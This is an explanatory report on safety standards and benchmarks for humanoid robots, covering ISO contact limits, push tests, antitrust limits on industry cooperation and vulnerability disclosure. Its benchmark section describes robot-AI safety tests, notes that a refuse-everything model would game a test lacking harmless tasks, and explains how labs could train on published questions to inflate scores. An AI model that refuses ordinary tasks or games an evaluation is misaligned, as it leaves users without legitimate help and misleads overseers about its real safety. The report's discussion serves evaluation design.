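The ISO working group is one of several bodies preparing rules for humanoids. In September 2025 an IEEE study group published the framework by Prather, Keller and their colleagues. More than 60 people, including researchers and people from industry, contributed over more than a year. The framework, which isn't itself a standard, divides the work so that ASTM leads on test methods, IEEE on ways of measuring performance, and ISO on the minimum level of safety.

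The group wants standards bodies to start by agreeing on how to classify humanoids, so that one for public places would have to meet stricter rules on stability and falling than one for a closed factory. This could help newcomers, since a small lab could start with the less demanding class. The group also recommends that companies keep gaining experience with humanoids near people instead of waiting for every standard to be finished. That would produce the data that standards committees need, but it would also expose people to robots before there is a standard way to test them.

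In the US, A3 is writing a technical report, TR R15.108, to give guidance on industrial robots that balance themselves before ISO finishes its standard. The report is quicker to write because it contains advice rather than requirements. FutureParty reported that A3 hoped to publish its recommendations within a year, or around the end of 2026. Agility Robotics contributes to both documents, so the arguments in one committee probably carry over to the other.

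China's programme is much larger and state-led. In August 2026 the industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, with more than 200 companies promoting and applying them, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The plan covers testing, technology, uses, safety and ethics. It also proposes a unique identifier for robots, which could help investigators trace a machine after an accident.

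Chinese companies cooperate on drafting standards even though they compete for the same customers. Regulators recently approved six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists Unitree, UBTECH and Xiaomi among the companies that worked on the perception standard, which is voluntary and is meant to make robots' abilities easier to compare. Most of the six cover what robots can do rather than how they might hurt someone.

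On 2 December the ministry announced plans for nine standards that companies would have to follow, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety, 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. Another, on ethics, would require robots to remind people that they are robots and would limit emotional attachment. The public can comment on the plans from 3 to 9 December. The standards have not been written yet, so it is too early to know how strict they will be.

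| Programme | Who leads it | What it will produce | Status | Must companies comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 25785-1 | National delegations that include makers, suppliers and consultants | Safety requirements for balancing robots at industrial sites | Committee draft by June 2026, publication due around mid-2028 | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| IEEE framework | A study group of more than 60 people | A plan for other bodies' standards | Published in September 2025 | No |
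| A3's TR R15.108 | A US trade association | Guidance on balancing industrial robots | Planned for about the end of 2026 | No |
| China's standards | The government, with companies helping to draft | At least 100 standards by 2028 | Six approved, nine mandatory ones planned | Yes, for the mandatory ones |

Companies can't walk away from a mandatory standard, because Chinese law forbids the sale of products that don't meet one. Such a standard could also reach more robots than any American agreement, because all five of the largest makers are Chinese. But the ministry that would set the limits also wants the industry to grow, so it may be as reluctant as a committee to write a rule that China's biggest companies would fail. In June it helped launch an initiative to build the capacity to deploy humanoids on the scale of 10,000 units.

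### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to ignore

A standard can have much of the force of law even when no law requires it. Large customers can write it into their contracts. Agility says it learned a great deal about industrial safety from the demands of early customers such as Amazon, where it deployed its Digit robot in 2023. Insurers can charge more to cover a robot that doesn't meet the standard, or refuse to cover it.

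Regulators and courts can also use a voluntary standard. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, can penalise an employer for exposing workers to a recognised hazard even if no specific rule covers it, and a consensus standard helps show that the industry recognised the hazard. An injured worker's lawyer can ask why a maker ignored a precaution that its competitors had agreed on. Following the standard helps a maker defend itself but doesn't guarantee that it will win.

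Safety standards are most closely tied to the law in Europe. The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Anyone who sells a machine in the EU, including a Chinese exporter, must assess its dangers and meet the regulation's basic safety requirements. Makers of most machines may check compliance themselves, but they need an independent check if a safety function relies on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether that includes a model that stops learning before the robot is sold.

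The regulation sets broad requirements, and technical standards provide the detail. If the European Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's official journal, it becomes a *harmonised standard*. A maker that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A maker that chooses a different design must show by other means that the robot is safe enough. This gives most companies a strong reason to follow the standard but still allows new designs that its writers didn't foresee.

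This also limits how far a committee can weaken a rule. The Commission can decline to cite a standard that doesn't meet the regulation's requirements, and a lenient standard that isn't cited would do little for companies that want an easier route into the European market. A manufacturer that dislikes a standard can still support a rival one, but the rival would have to pass the same check to bring the same legal benefit.

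European standards bodies began adopting ISO 25785-1 in January 2026. *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (ISS, 2026), an entry in the Serbian standards institute's catalogue, links the project to the Machinery Regulation but doesn't mark it as harmonised. If ISO keeps to its timetable, the regulation will have applied for about a year and a half before the standard appears. Until then, anyone selling a walking robot in Europe will have to prove it is safe without an agreed way to measure how safely it falls.

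## Shared injury limits, test methods and benchmarks

An agreed way to measure falls would suit many of the people who want labs to compete on safety, as well as those who want them to share. Labs could share ways to measure safety and still compete on the results, as carmakers do with crash ratings. Makers of robot arms already share a list of limits on how hard a robot may press on or bump into each part of the body.

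### A trapped finger, measured four ways

Suppose a robot hand closes on a worker's finger. The injury limit is the force the finger can take, which is 140 newtons in the international guidance, about the weight of 14 kilograms. A test method might be to close the robot's hand on a sensor with a spring as stiff as a finger and record the highest force. The test becomes a benchmark if every lab tests the same grips at the same speeds, so that buyers can compare the results. A pass mark is the result a buyer, insurer or regulator requires before accepting a robot, such as staying under 140 newtons in 99 trials out of 100.

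Labs can agree on injury limits, test methods and benchmarks while disagreeing about the pass mark. The dispute over one severe injury per million hours is about a pass mark. Walking robots lack an agreed test method for balance, and a pass mark is of little use without one.

### How volunteers' pain became a robot standard

German accident insurers, who pay for workplace injuries, started the work on contact limits. Robot arms were about to be used without safety fences, and nobody knew how hard one could bump a person without causing harm. KANBrief (2014) reports that an expert committee of DGUV, the insurers' association, helped to commission the research and also sat on the ISO committee responsible for robot safety. Like the American insurers who pay for crash tests, the German insurers had a financial interest in preventing injuries.

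*Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) reports the main experiment, in which researchers at the University of Mainz tested 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, including 40 metalworkers. According to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015), the researchers held the body part still while a machine pressed a small, square plunger with rounded edges against it with steadily increasing force. The volunteer pushed a button when the pressure began to hurt.

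DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports 12,047 measurements from three rounds of tests, which caused 16 small bruises. Pain thresholds varied widely. In the chewing muscle, half of the volunteers felt pain at 15 newtons or less, a tenth at 9 or less, and another tenth only above 26. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference.

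ISO published its limits in 2016 in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It set the pressure limits at the 75th percentile of the volunteers' pain thresholds, so about three quarters of them would have felt at least slight pain at the limit. The choice of percentile was the committee's judgment, and a more cautious committee could have chosen the 10th percentile from the same measurements.

The limits also rest on less evidence than the number of measurements suggests. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* that only the pressure limits come from the Mainz volunteers. ISO took the limits for blunt contact from older literature and treated them as preliminary. This helps explain why the specification allows a force of 65 newtons on the face, although most volunteers felt pain there at much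 lower forces when the small plunger pressed on one spot.

Behrens and colleagues therefore tested 112 people at 28 places on the body. They left out the neck muscle because their doctors feared a blow could damage the nerves beneath. For impacts they used a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms, pulling it back slightly further each time until the volunteer said it hurt. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so they wouldn't tense up before the blow. Men's and women's pain thresholds differed in some parts of the body, so a limit that suits a mostly male workforce may be too high for a mixed one.

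Other teams have repeated the work elsewhere. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men at 15 sites on the body. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* compared the force at which 40 men first felt pain with the most they could bear. On average, pain began at 24 to 107 newtons, depending on the body part, and became unbearable at 90 to 430. A limit near the onset of pain therefore leaves some margin before severe pain. But results differ considerably between studies. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which tested 37 people, attributes the differences to how each team made contact with the body.

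No robot maker had to disclose an accident or a design for any of this, and outsiders could check and correct the results because the methods were public. The standard has changed more slowly than the science. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that ISO carried the 2016 limits over unchanged into ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for installing industrial robots. The limits are in a non-binding annex. But *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) notes that the main text now requires companies to measure force and pressure wherever an application relies on limiting them, which the 2011 edition did not.

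### From a force to a speed

A robot's controller can't directly obey a limit of 65 newtons, because the force arises only after contact. Engineers have to turn it into a speed that is safe beforehand. They treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring stands for the flesh. The spring stores the most energy when the robot and the body part are moving at the same speed, and that energy must not exceed what the flesh can take:

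½ × μ × *v*² = *F*² / (2*k*)

This gives the highest permitted speed:

*v* = *F* / √(μ × *k*), where μ = 1 / (1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂)

*F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the parts of the robot's and the person's mass that take part in the collision. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) gives the specification's values for the face as 65 newtons for *F*, 75,000 newtons per metre for *k* and 4.4 kilograms for *m*₂.

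Zanella and colleagues apply the formula to the Panda, a light research arm from the German company Franka Emika. The specification adds the load to half the mass of the arm's moving parts, which gives 5.5 kilograms for an empty Panda. Then μ is 2.45 kilograms, and the arm may move at up to 65 / √(2.45 × 75,000), or 0.15 metres per second. If the person's head is against a wall and can't move, *m*₂ is effectively infinite, μ rises to 5.5 kilograms and the limit drops to 0.10 metres per second.

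Pressure can lower the limit further. The force on a patch of skin is the pressure multiplied by the area of contact. Suppose the skin can take 100 newtons per square centimetre and the robot touches it with a tool edge of half a square centimetre. The force must then stay below 50 newtons instead of 65, and the permitted speed falls from 0.15 to 0.12 metres per second.

The table adds three cases to the two for the Panda. The humanoid case uses half the mass of a 60-kilogram robot, which is only a rough guide because the rule was meant for robot arms.

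| Robot | Person's head | Robot mass counted | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda arm | Free to move | 5.5 kg | 0.15 m/s |
| Panda arm | Against a wall | 5.5 kg | 0.10 m/s |
| An arm half as heavy | Free to move | 2.8 kg | 0.18 m/s |
| Humanoid walking into someone | Free to move | 30 kg | 0.12 m/s |
| Humanoid walking into someone | Against a wall | 30 kg | 0.04 m/s |

The shared limit lets makers compete on how fast their arms can safely move. A company that halves the weight of its arm may run it 20% faster, and customers pay for speed. Better sensors could bring a larger gain. Zanella and colleagues calculate that if sensors could confirm that a robot could hit only someone's torso or arm, and that the person had room to recoil, the robot could move more than ten times as fast as one whose speed must always be safe for a trapped face. Makers can also compete on padding. *Effect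 of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) used the specification's limits to calculate safe speeds for arms from two rivals, Universal Robots and KUKA, with and without a protective skin.

These limits are impractical for a walking humanoid, which would need more than a minute to cross a ten-metre room at 0.12 metres per second. Its maker would instead have to rely on keeping the robot away from people's heads, and the limits don't help anyone judge how well that works.

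### What the limits leave out

The limits cover bumps and pinches, and a robot falling onto someone is far outside their range. By the formula above, the pelvis has the highest energy limit of any body part, at about 2.6 joules. A toppling 60-kilogram humanoid releases 470 joules, about 180 times as much. Even if only a fiftieth of that energy went into the person underneath, it would exceed the limit.

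Researchers can't safely drop robots on volunteers to find a pain limit for falls. Zanella and colleagues explain that knowledge of serious injuries comes mainly from dead bodies, crash dummies and reconstructed accidents. This evidence shows what breaks a skull but is a poor guide to where slight injury begins. Robot makers could borrow much of it from car safety research.

The Mainz data all came from healthy adults, so they don't cover children, and DGUV warns that the results don't readily apply to sick people. The specification rules out contact with sharp objects, so it gives no safe speed for a robot carrying a knife. Zanella and colleagues add that the standards give little guidance on long contact, as when a person and a robot carry a table together and the strain builds up in the person's back.

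ISO 10218 also excludes robots for homes, robots that serve the public, and arms on mobile platforms. Tests designed for factories can mislead elsewhere. For example, testers check whether a robot's sensors detect people by using cylinders covered in black material that reflects as little light as corduroy trousers. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck et al., 2026) warns that such tests assume healthy workers who know about the robot's dangers. That assumption fails for a toddler in a shop, who doesn't know to step back.

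### Pushing robots over

Standards bodies have more experience testing whether robots can cross difficult ground. The US measurement institute, NIST, designed courses of ramps, stairs and uneven blocks for bomb-disposal and rescue robots, and ASTM turned them into standard tests. A tester can build the courses from ordinary timber and count how many times a robot gets through. ASTM also has a group working on legged robots, and the IEEE framework would put ASTM in charge of test methods for humanoids.

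A robot that can cross rough ground may still fall when someone bumps into it. Engineers have traditionally tested for this by shoving robots, kicking them or poking them with sticks, but nobody can repeat those blows exactly. In 2024 Bowen Weng and colleagues instead used a pneumatic ram of a kind other industries use for impact tests. They struck Agility's Digit robot from the front as it walked on the spot and compared three balancing controllers, one of them commercial. The best withstood a blow with about as much momentum as an Olympic boxer's straight punch.

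A test like this could become a benchmark long before anyone knows how often humanoids injure people. If a robot survives 30 identical pushes, a tester can rule out a fall rate much above 10% per push, and surviving 300 would lower that limit to 1%. A small lab could run the test in days but would need years to prove a low injury rate. The result applies only to that push, though, so a robot that passes may still trip over a cable.

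A benchmark for falls would also have to measure what happens when a robot loses its balance. Testers could let the robot topple onto a crash dummy and record the force on the dummy's head. Makers would then have a reason to go beyond improving balance and build robots that fold up or turn away as they fall.

### Asking a model what it would do

Researchers have begun to test the decisions of robots that run on learned models, as well as their movements. Force limits and push tests cannot show, for example, whether a robot will hand a hot drink to a child.

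Google DeepMind released the best-known of these tests, ASIMOV, in March 2025. Its researchers used AI to turn images from robots' cameras and injury reports from hospitals into situations that a robot might face. They asked models which actions were acceptable and scored how often the answers matched people's. The best score, 84.3%, came from a model that had been given a list of rules for robots. AI-generated lists worked better than lists that people wrote.

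ASIMOV-2.0 followed that September. It includes generated videos in which a safe scene turns dangerous, to test whether a model detects the danger and intervenes. It also tests whether models stay within a particular robot's limits, such as the heaviest box it may lift. The researchers tested leading models from other companies as well as Google's, but that doesn't mean rival robot makers have adopted the benchmark.

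University researchers have built tests in which a model has to act in a simulated home. One of them, SafeAgentBench, has 750 tasks covering ten kinds of hazard. SafeAgentBench tested nine designs for a robot's planning software, and even the most cautious refused only 10% of the dangerous tasks when the instructions were detailed. It also includes harmless tasks, because otherwise a robot that refused every task would get a perfect score.

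IS-Bench tests whether a model takes precautions at the right moment. Its 161 household scenarios contain 388 risks. Scoring depends on the order of events, so turning off the stove counts only if the robot does it when it should. Prompting the models to think about safety made them more careful, but they often failed to finish the task. A maker that advertised only its safety score could hide those failures.

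These results date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since replaced the models, so the results are a poor guide to how today's robots would perform. They are better evidence that researchers can compare rivals' models without seeing how the models work. Researchers can also use force limits and push tests to compare rivals' machines this way.

### What a high score might hide

A public test gives developers a reason to tailor their products to it, as carmakers did when they strengthened only the driver's side. A robotics lab could train its model on ASIMOV's published questions. Testers usually respond by keeping some questions secret. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 questions and publishes 200 of them, chosen at random. A model that gets 96% of the published questions right but only 80% of the secret ones has probably learned the published answers.

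Secret test questions don't stay secret for long. If a model runs on its maker's servers, the maker can read each question as it arrives, so the tester must keep writing new ones or run the model on a computer the maker can't monitor. Secrecy also makes the test less useful to an honest lab, which learns that its robot failed but not why. To help such labs, the tester could publish old questions as new ones replace them. Physical tests are easier to protect. If the tester randomly varies the direction and timing of each push, it can publish the whole procedure, because the best way to prepare is to build a robot that is hard to knock over.

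The objection that simulated scores may not predict injuries is harder to answer. Most benchmarks count every hazard equally, but robots meet some hazards far more often than others. Suppose a household robot passes a child on the stairs 100 times a week and carries a hot pan once. One model makes a mistake with 10% of pans and never on the stairs, and another does the reverse. They get the same score on a test with equal numbers of both hazards, but the first makes a mistake about once in ten weeks and the second about ten times a week. To weight the questions properly, testers would need data on how often robots meet each hazard, which makers keep to themselves.

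Crash ratings earned trust because researchers could compare them with years of real accidents. Nobody can yet do that for a humanoid benchmark, so for now a high score is weak evidence that a robot is safe, though buyers can reasonably treat a low score as a warning.

Even a test based on sound physics can give inaccurate predictions. In *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) used the formula for contact force on four commercial arms, then measured the forces when each arm struck a device that imitated a trapped hand or back. Some predictions were wrong by more than 100 newtons. They were often too low for hands, which is the dangerous kind of error, and mostly too high for backs, which would slow the robot unnecessarily. Measuring is more reliable but takes time. The team estimated that checking three points of contact and two body parts would take over five hours, and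 a factory would have to repeat the measurements whenever it rearranged the robot's work.

They also found that the specification's definitions contradicted each other, so two laboratories acting in good faith could approve speeds that differ by a factor of six. In one place, whether a contact counts as brief depends on the person being able to pull away, and in another it also depends on how long the force lasts. Many arms spring back as soon as they detect resistance, so they may trap a hand for only an instant. If the tester treats this as a blow to a free hand, the formula allows the Panda arm about 1.4 metres per second. If the tester assumes that the hand can't move but keeps the higher force limit for brief contact, it allows 0.43. With the lower limit for lasting contact, it allows only 0.22.

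Independent laboratories can correct for makers who overstate how safe their robots are, but only if the laboratories get the same results for the same robot. To check this, they could all test one robot and compare results before testing any products on the market. They would also need to buy robots as ordinary customers do, so that a maker couldn't send them a specially prepared one.

### Who writes the test

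A company that writes a safety test may unintentionally write one that its own robot passes. Heavy robots do better in a test that uses a push of fixed strength, because they are harder to knock over, while light robots do better in one that measures how hard they land on a dummy. If the maker of a heavy robot wrote a benchmark with only the push test, its robot would look safer than it is. Publishing both results separately would be fairer than combining them into a single score, since any formula for doing so would favour some makers over others.

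The pain limits avoided most of this trouble because insurers paid for the research and university scientists did it. But complete independence is rare in a small field. One of Kirschner's co-authors owned shares in Franka Emika, which made one of the four arms they tested. He disclosed this in the paper, and the findings don't obviously favor Franka's arm.

Memmesheimer and colleagues let each team help design its own test. From 2023 to 2025 they evaluated a robot that cleaned parks, one that cleaned pedestrian underpasses and one that helped visitors in a library. The teams proposed measures suited to their robots, and a panel that included experts in workplace safety and certification revised the measures over seven events. The resulting tests were fair to each robot but allowed few direct comparisons. The researchers concluded that testers of such varied machines should share a procedure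 for choosing measures, which must include safety, rather than a fixed set of measures.

That would disappoint a buyer who wants to know which of two robots is safer. But the three robots did very different jobs. Two humanoids that carry bins in warehouses have much more in common, so a fixed benchmark makes sense for them, just as crash testers can compare two family cars without comparing either with a bus.

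### Nvidia's Halos for Robotics

Labs can also buy shared safety tools from a supplier. Nvidia, whose chips run many robots' AI models, launched Halos for Robotics in June 2026. *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap* (Dotson, 2026) describes it as a combination of an industrial computer, a system for connecting sensors, and software for safety functions. One application lets a robot use cameras elsewhere in the building to see what its own cameras can't. Agility was the first company to use Halos, for robots in factories and warehouses.

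Nvidia also runs an accredited inspection laboratory that helps customers prepare for certification by outside bodies such as TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, so Nvidia doesn't make the final decision on whether a robot is safe.

Halos could help small makers most. A start-up that sells 300 robots may not be able to develop its own safety computer, but it can buy one that Nvidia has developed for many customers. Nvidia earns money from each sale, which gives it a reason to keep improving the system that a volunteer committee doesn't have. If Nvidia finds a fault while working with one maker, it can fix the software for all of them without any maker having to tell a rival about the fault.

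Under the same arrangement, one undiscovered fault could affect many companies' robots at once. Nvidia also decides what Halos costs, which features it includes and how long to keep fixing older versions. A maker that has based its robot and certificates on Halos would find it expensive to switch. Nvidia has no obvious reason to favour one humanoid maker over another, but it has reason to favour designs that need its chips.

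A maker can use Halos and still build a robot that falls on people, because the maker designs the walking controller and the padding itself. A buyer who sees "Built with Halos" learns which parts are inside the robot but not how it performs. A public push test would measure this for any robot, including one that runs on a competitor's chips. Universal Robots and KUKA could both use ISO's contact limits without buying from the same supplier.

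## When cooperation suppresses competition or spreads dangerous knowledge

Universal Robots and KUKA can use the same contact limits without discussing their next products. Most other ways of sharing safety practices require rivals to talk, and some of what they say could help attackers as well as engineers. The case for sharing assumes that labs can organise it without doing harm, which carmakers have twice given competition authorities reason to doubt.

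### Smog devices and a promise to wait

In the early 1950s researchers discovered that cars caused much of the smog over American cities. On 1 July 1955 the big US carmakers agreed to exchange all their technical data on pollution-control devices and to license the patents to each other. This resembles what advocates of sharing want from robotics labs, but the carmakers also agreed not to publish their results or offer a device to the public until all of them consented, so the most reluctant company could hold back the rest.

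In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued four carmakers and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association, accusing them of using their cooperation to delay cleaner cars. One of the devices, according to TIME, was a $5 to $10 connection developed by General Motors that fed unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine. All new cars had it from the 1963 models onwards, but the department alleged that the companies could have fitted it a year earlier and agreed to wait. It also alleged that executives had falsely called it "technologically impossible" to put new exhaust controls on all 1966 models, and that the companies fitted the controls only because outside firms had developed similar devices.

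No court decided whether this was true. According to *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 1970), a grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, and the companies settled the lawsuit after eight months of talks without admitting anything.

Dozens of states, cities and individuals sued separately, and many wanted the companies to fit controls to old cars at their own expense. Judge Real (1973, *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*) assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to delay, but dismissed the claims because antitrust law exists to protect competition, not clean air. He added that exchanging licences was not illegal in itself.

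The carmakers might have moved slowly without any agreement. A driver who pays for a cleaner car gets almost none of the benefit, so no company could expect to win many customers by installing the device first. But doing so would show regulators that the device worked, and they might then require it from every carmaker. An agreement to wait removes that risk. Robot makers could be similarly tempted to hold back a safeguard that protects passers-by rather than buyers.

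The 1969 settlement barred the companies even from sharing confidential information about emission controls, according to a summary of *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (Curtis, 1981). In 1981 the Justice Department and the companies tried to let the settlement lapse, but the judge stopped them because they had skipped the required public procedure. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) then allowed joint research, but still banned any agreement to delay a device or to restrict a company's choice of when to install it. It also made the companies license the patents from the old agreement for free to anyone who asked, which turned a club good into something close to a public good.

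### How German carmakers agreed not to clean too well

Many diesel cars remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue. Cleaning more thoroughly takes more fluid, so the driver has to refill the tank sooner:

fluid used per kilometre = tank size / distance between refills

Suppose a car's tank holds 16 litres of exhaust-cleaning fluid and the carmaker wants it to last 16,000 kilometres. The car can then use only 1 litre per 1,000 kilometres. A rival that used 1.5 litres to clean the exhaust better would need a 24-litre tank, or its drivers would have to refill after about 10,700 kilometres. Carmakers that agree on tank size and refill distance therefore limit how well their cars can clean exhaust, even if they never discuss pollution.

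Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group made this kind of agreement at technical meetings between June 2009 and October 2014. The European Commission found that they had agreed on tank sizes and how far a car could drive between refills, exchanged estimates of average fluid use, and avoided competing to clean better than the law required, although they had the technology. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million by revealing the cartel. The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for holding back technical development, without fixing prices or dividing up markets.

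BMW accepted its €372.8 million share of the fine but denies that customers lost anything. Rebstock (2021), in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, a BMW press release, admits only to "excessive transparency", saying that the talks were meant to get filling stations to stock AdBlue and that BMW fitted larger tanks than the working groups had agreed. Even if true, this was no defence, because the Commission treated the agreement as illegal by its nature and didn't have to show that it made any car dirtier. The case shows that engineers' meetings with a legitimate purpose can turn into a cartel, but not how much extra pollution this one caused.

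The European Commission's competition department also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation it did not object to. The table gives its reasons, from *Case AT.40178* (2021), beside comparable steps robot makers might take.

| What the carmakers did | Objection? | Reason | Comparable step for robot makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised the AdBlue filler neck | No | Every bottle and pump fits, and cleaning doesn't suffer | A common connector for emergency-stop remotes |
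| Set minimum quality requirements for parts | No | Each company can demand more | A minimum strength for joint brakes |
| Discussed how to warn drivers to refill | No | Customers don't choose a car for its warnings | A common warning sound |
| Shared data on expected AdBlue demand | No, if anonymous and combined | Suppliers needed it to plan | Pooled injury rates |
| Prepared a joint position on future laws | No, if used only for lobbying | It doesn't coordinate what they sell | Joint comments on a draft regulation |
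| Agreed on tank sizes and refill distances | Yes | It limited competition to clean better than the law required | A promise not to stop faster than a standard requires |

An agreement that sets a minimum level of safety can look the same from outside as one that caps it. Suppose three labs' robots stop in 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 seconds. If the labs agree that every robot must stop within 0.8 seconds, the third lab has to improve and the first can still advertise its faster stop. If they agree that no robot will stop in less than 0.8 seconds, the first two labs must give up their advantage. Either way, buyers might eventually see three robots that all stop in 0.8 seconds. An investigator would tell the agreements apart by asking whether a lab could break the agreement by making its robot safer.

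Labs can limit how safe their robots are without promising each other anything. If each lab tells the others that its next robot will only just meet the standard, none has to worry that a rival will do better. The Commission objected to the carmakers' exchange of information because it removed each company's uncertainty about what the others would do.

### What competition law now allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing regardless of the justification, but weigh the harm of most other cooperation against its benefits, an approach called the *rule of reason*. Congress guaranteed this treatment to joint research in 1984 and to standards bodies in 2004. Research ventures and standards bodies that notify the government are also liable only for actual damages, instead of three times that amount. This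 protection doesn't extend to the companies on a standards body's committees.

Labs have less official advice on antitrust law than they used to, although the law itself is the same. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, in 2023 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their long-standing safe harbours for exchanging information, which many companies and associations had relied on. In December 2024 they also withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Baker McKenzie's *United States* explains that the guidelines had included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not challenge. Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reports that the agencies argued these zones risked creating protections with no basis in law, and that the guidelines failed to account for newer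 technology such as AI.

In early 2026 the Justice Department (2026) and the FTC asked the public what new guidance should cover. They were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement seems to have appeared since. A cautious lab can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance.

The EU's rules, revised in 2023, are more detailed. Competitors may generally do joint research without individual scrutiny if their combined market share is no more than 25% and they avoid certain restrictions, such as limits on output. Agibot alone accounts for more than 25% of humanoid shipments. A venture above the threshold can still be legal, but its members must assess that themselves. Agreements on standards are normally allowed if anyone in the market can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary,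 and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. China also prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict new technology, but can exempt agreements that improve products or unify standards.

Companies can abuse even an open procedure for setting safety standards. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code, arguing that it was a fire hazard. They recruited about 230 people to join the fire-safety association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to allow plastic failed by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel conduit makers could still be liable under antitrust law.

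### Pooling data, limiting speed and delaying a launch

Robotics labs could probably pool injury data legally if a neutral body held the data and published only combined figures. But if only two labs contribute, each can subtract its own hours from the total and learn the other's. This gets harder with more labs, though the others could still estimate a very large member's hours. One of the withdrawn US safe harbours, written for healthcare, required at least five contributors, none accounting for more than 25% of a statistic, and data at least three months old. Agibot and Unitree would both have exceeded 25% if their data were in proportion to their third-quarter shipments. The labs should also leave out prices, customers' names and launch dates, which aren't needed to study falls.

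An agreed speed limit would be riskier, since customers pay for speed. A standards committee could recommend that humanoids walk no faster than 0.5 metres per second within reach of a person, publish the injury evidence behind the figure, and let a maker go faster if it showed that its robot was equally safe. That would set a minimum level of safety and leave labs free to compete on better sensors and padding. If the five largest makers privately agreed on the same limit, they would look much more like a cartel, particularly if it suited their existing robots. A limit on force, like ISO's for robot arms, would restrict competition less than a limit on speed.

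Jointly delaying a product carries the most legal risk of the three. Suppose several labs agreed not to sell a household humanoid before 2029 because none could yet make one safe around children. They might be right about the danger, but in a 1978 case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself threatened public safety. Any lab can still choose on its own to delay its robot, and labs can jointly ask the government to make everyone wait.

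In September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, called for rivals to get antitrust permission to coordinate a slower pace of development. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied in general terms that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). A lawsuit that month alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had already coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paying subscribers (AP, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

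Antitrust experts mostly oppose an exemption, judging by the small panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most thought existing law was adequate but official guidance would help. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that if regulators accepted safety as an excuse for reducing competition, they would soon hear other excuses. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. These views are more encouraging for robotics labs than they may seem, because most of what the labs could usefully share, such as test methods and warnings about falls, doesn't require anyone to slow down.

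### Telling the maker before telling the world

Some knowledge is dangerous to share even if it doesn't concern prices or launch dates. Suppose a researcher finds that a warehouse robot's radio link accepts stop commands from outsiders. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the researcher tells the maker privately and they agree on a publication date, often about 90 days later. The maker distributes a fix, and then the two publish the details so that customers know to install it and other makers can check their own robots.

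Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that an attacker will find the flaw independently. Over three months of secrecy, the chance is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If the researcher published at once, every attacker could read about the flaw while all the robots were still vulnerable. Keeping it secret for three months makes sense if the maker uses that time to repair the robots. If the maker does nothing, the chance that an attacker finds the flaw rises to 71% after two years, and customers still don't know they are in danger. A publication deadline gives the maker a reason to repair the robots.

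In September 2025 two researchers published a flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. A nearby attacker could take control of a robot, which could then infect others. The researchers said they had contacted Unitree that May and that it had stopped replying in July. Days after they published, Unitree announced it had completed most of the repairs. The timing suggests that publicity helped, though the company may already have been working on the repairs.

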